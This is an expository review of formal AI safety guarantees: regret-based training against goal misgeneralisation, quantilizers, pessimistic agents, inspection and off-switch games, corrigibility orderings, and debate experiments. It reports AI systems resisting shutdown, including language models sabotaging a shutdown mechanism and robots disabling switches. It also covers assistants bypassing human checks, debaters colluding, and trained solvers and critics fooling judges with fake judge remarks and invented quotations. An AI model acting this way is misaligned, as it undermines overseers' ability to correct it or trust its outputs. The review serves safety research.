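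The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average score over a fixed mix of levels. No practical method finds the exact maximum, so the theorem assumes that training finds some policy whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in later use and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true score there.

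For example, let $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.01, let every later level be distinguishing, and let $C$ be 0.5. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 point per level in 1% of the training levels, so its average is within 0.01 of the best. In later use, it loses more than half a point per level. The theorem shows only that training could end with this policy. Whether it does depends on which policies the learning method tends to find.

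In the second theorem, an adversary replaces the fixed mix and picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible then has a true score within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every mix of levels.

The proof is short because the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could play every level perfectly and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so on average over any mix of levels. If the mouse can't see the whole maze, perfect play in every level may be impossible, and the bound loosens by the regret that even the best policy can't avoid. It also loosens in proportion to any weakness in the adversary.

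Maximin doesn't give the same protection. If walls completely surround the cheese in one maze, every policy scores 0 there, so every policy has a worst score of 0. Maximin then ranks a mouse that finds the cheese in other mazes no higher than one that never does. Regret in the sealed maze is also 0 for every policy, so an adversary that looks for regret picks other mazes, where the policy could have done better.

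### The grid-world experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze on a 15×15 grid:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is in the top-left corner in ordinary training levels and elsewhere in distinguishing ones.
- In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and the dish are together in ordinary levels and apart in distinguishing ones. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and only opening chests counts. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting too many.

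They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

The standard method, domain randomisation, trains on levels drawn from the fixed mix. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a stock of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the levels in its stock. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

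The last two methods need to estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible score. The practical estimate uses the highest score the agent has achieved in the level. For comparison, the experiments also used the exact best score, which can be calculated only because the mazes are simple.

Domain randomisation produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. When 1% of the training levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact best scores, did well in all three environments even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

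With the practical estimate, though, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high score there by luck. The estimated best score is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too low, and the adversary chooses those levels too seldom. ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels made this error more damaging.

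The approach assumes that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels. When training included no such levels, the regret-based methods failed too, except for versions of ACCEL whose edits could create them. The approach also assumes that the simulator can represent the situation, and it offers no protection otherwise.

The designer's reward must also be right in those rare levels. Suppose the designer rewards reaching the corner when the cheese is somewhere else. A mouse that goes for the cheese would then seem to have high regret, and the adversary would concentrate training on changing that behavior. The second theorem's guarantee holds for any mix of levels in the simulator, but only for the goal the reward describes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels.

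### Quantilizers

A planner can limit the harm from a badly specified goal, without knowing the true one, by staying close to some ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor's $q$-quantilizer, proposed in 2015, ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as what a human might do, by how well they serve the stated goal. It then picks at random from the top share $q$ of that distribution, in proportion to each action's original probability.

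A 0.1-quantilizer therefore makes no action more than 10 times as likely as it was before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, this implies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(a)]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(a)].$$

If the base behaviour has an expected cost of 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody has specified what the cost is or which actions cause it.

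A planner that simply maximises the stated goal can do far more damage. If a human would take some extreme action one time in a million, and the action does 1,000 points of hidden damage, it adds 0.001 to the human's expected damage. If that action scores highest on the stated goal, the maximiser always takes it and does 1,000 points of damage, while the quantilizer's expected damage from it is at most 0.01. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, quantilizing is also the best strategy among those that limit expected damage in this way.

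A quantilizer's protection comes from spreading its choices over many actions. Adding a penalty for unusual actions to the stated goal doesn't give the same protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that a planner with such a penalty still tends to settle on a single action, and all the hidden damage could be in that one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into a stated part $U$ and a hidden part $I$. Suppose $I$ is never positive and averages at least $-k$ in human demonstrations. The quantilizer's true average is then at least its average of $U$ minus $k/q$. Here is an example with $k=0.1$:

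| Share $q$ | Average stated reward | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best $q$ depends on how much higher the top actions score than ordinary ones and on how much hidden harm the demonstrations contain. If the top actions score only slightly higher, imitation has the better guarantee.

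An unsafe base behaviour weakens the guarantee. If the human's expected cost is 0.2, the bound for $q=0.1$ is 2. Hidden benefits from some actions can also offset large hidden losses from others, so that the average looks safe. In the example, suppose that each of the lower-ranked 90% of demonstrations brings a hidden benefit of 1 point. Each demonstration in the top tenth could then carry a hidden loss of 10 points, and the average hidden effect would still be −0.1. The quantilizer keeps only the top tenth, so its guaranteed average falls from 8 to −1. Carey shows that if the hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

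*When to use quantilization* argues that a general-purpose, autonomous system faces this last case, because its actions could have enormous hidden effects in either direction. The post leaves open whether some narrower but important tasks meet the quantilizer's conditions.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system quantilizes separately at each of three steps with $q=0.1$, a particular sequence of actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. When the harm comes from the whole sequence, expected harm can therefore rise from 0.001 to 1.

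Carey's experiments gave mixed results. The three tasks were video games or simulations with a deliberately misleading stated reward. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so a trained maximiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on the true score in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with the smallest $q$, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden rewards. But the quantilizers had to learn the human's behaviour from a limited number of recordings, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting errors.

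### A pessimistic agent

Quantilizers limit how much more often a system acts harmfully than the base policy it samples from. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that probably won't be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if nobody thought to warn it about that kind of event.

The agent considers many models of the world, each of which predicts both observations and rewards. It also has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose actions for it:

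1. The agent ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a number $\beta$, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy whose worst expected reward across these models is highest.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. If the mentor would do better than the agent's worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action.
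4. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst case of 0.

Suppose opening a certain valve would flood a building, and nobody has ever opened it. One of the agent's models, $\mu_E$, makes the same predictions as the true model until the valve opens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Observations made before the valve opens therefore can't favor the true model over $\mu_E$. While the agent keeps $\mu_E$, opening the valve has a worst case of 0, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

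The theorem turns this into a bound. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of that model, the agent never causes the event for the first time, over its whole lifetime, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The remaining risk is that misleading observations temporarily make the true model, and $\mu_E$ with it, look too improbable to keep. If the prior probability $w(\mu_E)$ is 0.001, setting $\beta$ to 0.95 guarantees nothing, while setting it to 0.99999 guarantees protection with 99% probability. The designers don't need to describe the event to get this protection, but they can't calculate the guaranteed probability without knowing $w(\mu_E)$.

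The theorem has several conditions:

- The true world is among the agent's models, and every reward that the agent actually receives is above some positive minimum.
- The models include every world that a computer could simulate within a certain limit on time and memory, and a program can detect the event within a related limit. A catastrophe that is too complex to recognise in this sense isn't covered.
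- The event hasn't happened before. After the first flood, the theorem no longer protects against a second.
- The mentor doesn't cause the event, since the bound applies only to actions that the agent chooses.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that if the agent's set of mentor models includes the true mentor, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses heads or tails with equal probability, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

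The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is cautious about everything new. It is as reluctant to try an untested cure as to flood a building. A larger $\beta$ gives better protection, but it also keeps more models that can lead the agent to reject an action. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The theorem doesn't establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor. No agent can have a general bound on regret in worlds that contain traps, because a single exploratory action may do permanent damage. The agent can also be run only with very simple sets of models, so any practical version would have to approximate it, and the theorem doesn't cover approximations.

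## Safety arguments that assume what an agent wants

A quantilizer limits harm through the way it picks its actions, so its guarantee doesn't cover a system that picks them differently. An overseer usually can't determine a trained system's goal by reading its code, and training can instil a different goal from the one it rewards. One response is to set incentives so that the system gains more by behaving well, but this works only if the overseer is right about what the system counts as a gain or a loss.

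### An inspection game

Suppose an agent can comply with a rule or violate it, and an overseer decides whether to inspect. Neither sees the other's choice first. Complying earns the agent 0. A violation gains it 1 if nobody inspects and costs it 9 if the overseer catches it. If the overseer inspects with probability $q$, violating averages

$$(1-q)-9q=1-10q.$$

At an inspection rate of 10% the agent gains nothing by violating, and at any higher rate it expects to lose.

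In general, a gain of $g$ and a penalty of $f$ require a rate of at least $g/(g+f)$. If the agent secretly gains 99 from an unseen violation, the overseer has to inspect 99/108 of the time, or about 92%. Now suppose each unseen violation costs the overseer 100:

| Inspection rate | Agent's average from violating, if the gain is 1 | Agent's average from violating, if the gain is 99 | Overseer's worst expected loss |
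|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 88.2 | 90 |
| 50% | −4 | 45 | 50 |
| 92% | −8.2 | −0.4 | 8 |
| 100% | −9 | −9 | 0 |

The last column is a security guarantee, which doesn't depend on the agent's payoffs. The middle columns are about incentives, so they depend on what the agent gains from a violation and how much it minds being caught. Both are equally uncertain, and an agent that doesn't mind being caught will violate at any detection rate below 100%.

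An agent that complies under 95% inspection might gain anything up to 171 from an unseen violation, so its compliance is no reason to cut inspections to 10%.

If each inspection reduces the overseer's payoff by 2, always inspecting loses the overseer 2 whatever the agent does. Inspecting just over 10% of the time loses about 0.2 if the agent's gain from violating really is 1, and about 90.2 if the agent violates anyway. The lower rate is better on average only if the overseer is more than 98% sure that the agent will be deterred.

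### Why a robot might accept being switched off

A designer could try to avoid the problem by building an agent that wants whatever its user wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such an agent would let a person turn it off. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The robot can go ahead, turn itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and leave the decision to the human. The robot's payoff is the same as the human's, but only the human knows $U$.

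Suppose the robot thinks $U$ is 10 with probability 80% and −20 with probability 20%. Going ahead averages 4. Leaving the decision to the human averages 8, because the human will stop the action whenever it is bad. For any beliefs the robot might have,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The left side is what the robot expects to get if a human who decides correctly makes the choice, and the right side is the best it can expect alone. The two differ whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The robot accepts being switched off by this human because the shutdown is evidence that the action was bad. A robot that expected only random shutdowns, such as those caused by lightning, would have no reason to leave its switch exposed, because they would give no evidence about the action.

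The robot has less incentive to wait for a human who makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, the average payoff from waiting is $8-12e$, so the robot waits only if $e$ is below 1/3. A robot that is 98% sure the action is good tolerates an error rate of only about 4%. If it is certain, it bypasses the human whenever there is any chance that the human would stop a good action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler on board.

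They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's decision depends strongly on $U$. The second is what being overruled would cost if the human's decision had nothing to do with $U$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

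The robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so making it as unsure as possible would make it less useful. The result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. *The Veto Variable* (2026) emphasises that a robot with another source of the same information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

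### When the robot wants something else

The off-switch game assumes that the robot already aims to maximize the human's utility and is uncertain only about what that utility is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI system to pursue a human's utility is itself a difficult open problem.

Suppose the robot instead values the action at 5 in every case and being switched off at 0. Going ahead earns it 5, while waiting earns 4 on average because the human says no a fifth of the time. So it disables the switch, however unsure it is about what the human wants. The human's average drops from 8 to 4 because the human now loses 20 in a fifth of cases.

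A switch that the robot physically can't disable or avoid would guarantee the human a payoff of at least 0 whatever the robot wanted, provided the human could tell a bad action from a good one in time to stop it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence over other instructions. Nobody built these models to satisfy the conditions of the off-switch game, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem.

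### Private information

Even a robot with the right goal may bypass a perfectly rational human if each knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that writes code to delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and both players get the same payoff if the code runs:

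| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the code doesn't run, both get 0. Suppose the assistant always asks before running anything. On version 1.0, running unknown code averages −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it averages 2, so the human agrees. The overall average payoff is 1.

The human and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The average payoff for legacy code is then 1. When the assistant asks, the human can infer that the code is modern, so the human refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, which Garber and colleagues prove is the best possible. Under this policy, the assistant bypasses the human half the time, and in half of those cases it runs code the human would have stopped.

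If the assistant could also say which type of code it had, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to report everything it has seen can always defer without loss. But partly improving communication, or giving the human more information, can make an assistant defer less.

In another version of the game there are three equally likely operating systems:

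| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask, which averages 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best plan averages 4/3. The assistant then runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B code, so that the human can infer the type from being asked and reject only version 1.0.

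Nothing in these examples is bad for the human according to the payoffs in the table. But the table may leave out something the human cares about, and an assistant that maximises those payoffs will then bypass the one check that could reveal the omission.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes the temptation to skip asking by making it worth more to the agent than anything the task can offer. A corrigible agent shuts down on request, neither prevents nor provokes the request, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise gets on with its work. Nayebi gives the agent five separate values, in order of weight:

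1. Waiting for approval scores 1, and acting or shutting down without it scores −1.
2. Any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works costs up to 1.
3. Making only true statements scores 1, and any false statement scores −1.
4. Closing off future options costs up to 1.
5. The task scores between $-B$ and $B$.

With $B=1$ and the full penalty for closing off options, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet his conditions. The agent loses 14 by refusing to wait. It could gain at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on future options and 2 on the task, a total of 13. Waiting also leaves the switch alone, so the agent always waits, whatever the human knows and however badly the human decides. This avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

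An agent that waits can still do harm if the human approves the wrong things. Nayebi proves that the human benefits on average by further assuming that the human switches the agent off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown given the available information, and that switching it off at the start is not itself harmful on average.

A real agent would have to learn the five values and would plan imperfectly. For a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or closes off options is at most

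$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{values}}),$$

where $C$ depends on the gaps between the weights and is 7/3 in the example. If $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is 0.01 and $\varepsilon_{\text{values}}$ is 0.005, the bound is 7%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but in the theorem $\varepsilon_{\text{values}}$ is the largest error in any possible situation. Like the bound on a Go program's evaluation errors, this condition is hard to verify.

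### Guarantees over many rounds

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents, but only under very strict conditions. Let $\gamma$ be how much the agent values each round relative to the one before, and let $W$ be the sum of its weights, with the last multiplied by $B$. The theorem requires three safety margins each to exceed $2W\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. One of these margins is at most the fourth weight, and $W$ is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The agent must therefore care very little about anything beyond the current round. With such a small $\gamma$, the bound on the probability of failure also grows at least ninefold with each extra round.

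The proof that the human benefits over many rounds has an even narrower scope, because it requires the expected task payoff in every safe situation to be at least $B$, the highest payoff the task can give. Even then, the formula allows no error in planning or learning.

A reader raised a related worry in a comment on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi's summary of the work. The reader argued that an agent that ranks its values strictly, and is never quite certain about the future, will always find some way to improve its top value slightly and so will never get to the others. Nayebi replied that the four safety values are tests of a single step, so the future doesn't affect them. The reader accepted this for the formal model but doubted that anyone knows how to train a system to ignore the future for four values and not for the fifth.

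Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of task value can outweigh it. They warn that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may answer differently on different days. An agent that learns values from people's choices will mistake this for irrationality, which gives it less reason to defer.

None of these designs protects an overseer whose agent has picked up different values. Nayebi proves that if an attacker has overwritten an agent's values, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the agent will ever misbehave. He argues that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible. However, a check that relies on sampled runs can miss rare failures.

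### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so each debater should want to expose the other's mistakes.

For example, suppose the claim is that the four-leaf tree from the first section is worth at least 3 to Max. A defender of the claim chooses Max's move, a challenger chooses Min's reply, and the judge looks only at the leaf they reach. The defender wins by going left, where the leaves are worth 3 and 5. If the claim were "at least 4", the challenger could win after either move, by choosing the 3 on the left or the 2 on the right. In both cases, the judge gets the right answer from a single leaf if both players play perfectly.

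A tree with 20 alternating moves and two options at each has more than a million leaves, but the judge reads only one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei used this idea to prove that with optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A judge with a single adviser can settle only questions whose answers have short proofs. These make up the class NP, which most researchers believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

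### What the judge has to assume

The proof guarantees the right verdict if the debater on the true side plays perfectly to win, whatever the other debater does. But the judge doesn't know which side is true, so both debaters need to want to win.

If the challenger wants a false claim to stand, it can avoid the leaf that refutes the claim. For the claim "at least 4", the defender goes left, the challenger chooses the 5, and the judge accepts the false claim. Two debaters who secretly want the same verdict are like a hidden team in a party game, except that here the team may include every player except the judge.

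Without the challenger, the judge would have to read $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves to confirm a true claim about the 20-move tree, because it must follow the defender's choice at each of ten turns and both possible replies each time. Debate reduces this to one leaf but relies on an assumption about what the challenger wants. If the judge instead tossed a coin for each of the challenger's moves, it would catch a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, whatever the defender wanted.

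### Arguments too long to check

The PSPACE result also assumes that debaters can find any flaw, however much computation this takes. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit an opponent without this ability by using an obfuscated argument. Such an argument might have 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong in a way that neither debater can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but if it can ask the judge to examine only one step and has to guess which, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of picking the flawed one.

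Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered with doubly-efficient debate in 2023. The defender must lay out its answer as a computation whose steps an honest opponent can repeat with a reasonable amount of work. The opponent finds the first step where its result differs, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs no more computing power than the original task required, even against an opponent with far more computing power. The protocol works only for questions that break down into checkable steps in this way.

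Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, allows looser arguments. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the process repeats on that claim. The estimator can reject an argument without finding its flaw. If it knows that one of 1,000 steps is wrong but not which, it can rate every step 99.9% likely and still deny that together they prove the conclusion. The guarantee requires the true answer to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't flip when the probabilities of its parts change slightly.

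Both protocols make honesty easier for a debater that wants to win, but neither makes a debater want to win. The judge can also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that formal analyses of debate treat the verifier as an algorithm that needs a few human judgments. When a person is the verifier, the paper makes its guarantee also depend on how often people carry out checks incorrectly.

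### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest large experiment on debate, tests whether it helps judges who start with a mistaken view. Its 507 human judges had to choose between two statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words.

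In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI system argued for one assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. The researchers also tested AI judges. These are the shares of correct answers before and after:

| Judge | Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individual people | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
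| Individual people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate produced statistically significant gains for individuals and for weighted votes. The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were also significant. The changes for people after consultancy, and after debate followed by a related question, were not significant.

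The result for human judges is encouraging but modest. Guessing would score 50%, and the debate group started well below that, so its judges could have improved merely by becoming less sure of their first answer. The consultancy group started at 51.3% and could not have improved this way. With groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, the difference between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance.

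The researchers assigned the debaters' sides by prompt, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when debaters have goals of their own. They also had to require each debater to keep to a consistent position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise have started to agree with each other.

One result is relevant to the hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts after a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

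The debaters' ability may matter too. According to Carro and colleagues, the earlier *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also made consultancy a fairer comparison by not forcing the consultant to defend false answers.

### Training debaters to win

If the judge needs debaters that want to win, an obvious step is to reward them for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both a solver, which proposed an answer, and a critic, which attacked it. The solver earned the share $r$ of the judge's votes that favoured it, and the critic earned $1-r$. In the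 comparison condition, the solver had to convince the judge with no critic present.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or the critic, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy held up for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer checker replaced the judge.

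The critic needed limits too. Without a word limit, it learned to sway the judge by writing at length and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless the designers limit what the players can do.

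They also tested debaters that started with the wrong goal. When they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the critic was also instructed to mislead. A critic told to confirm correct solutions likewise learned to attack them, because attacking earned more reward.

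So rewards can displace a goal that comes from a prompt. Kenton and colleagues call their test mild and leave goals acquired in training to future work. A debater with such a goal might argue to win as long as winning served that goal, and its training record would then look the same as that of a debater that only wanted to win.
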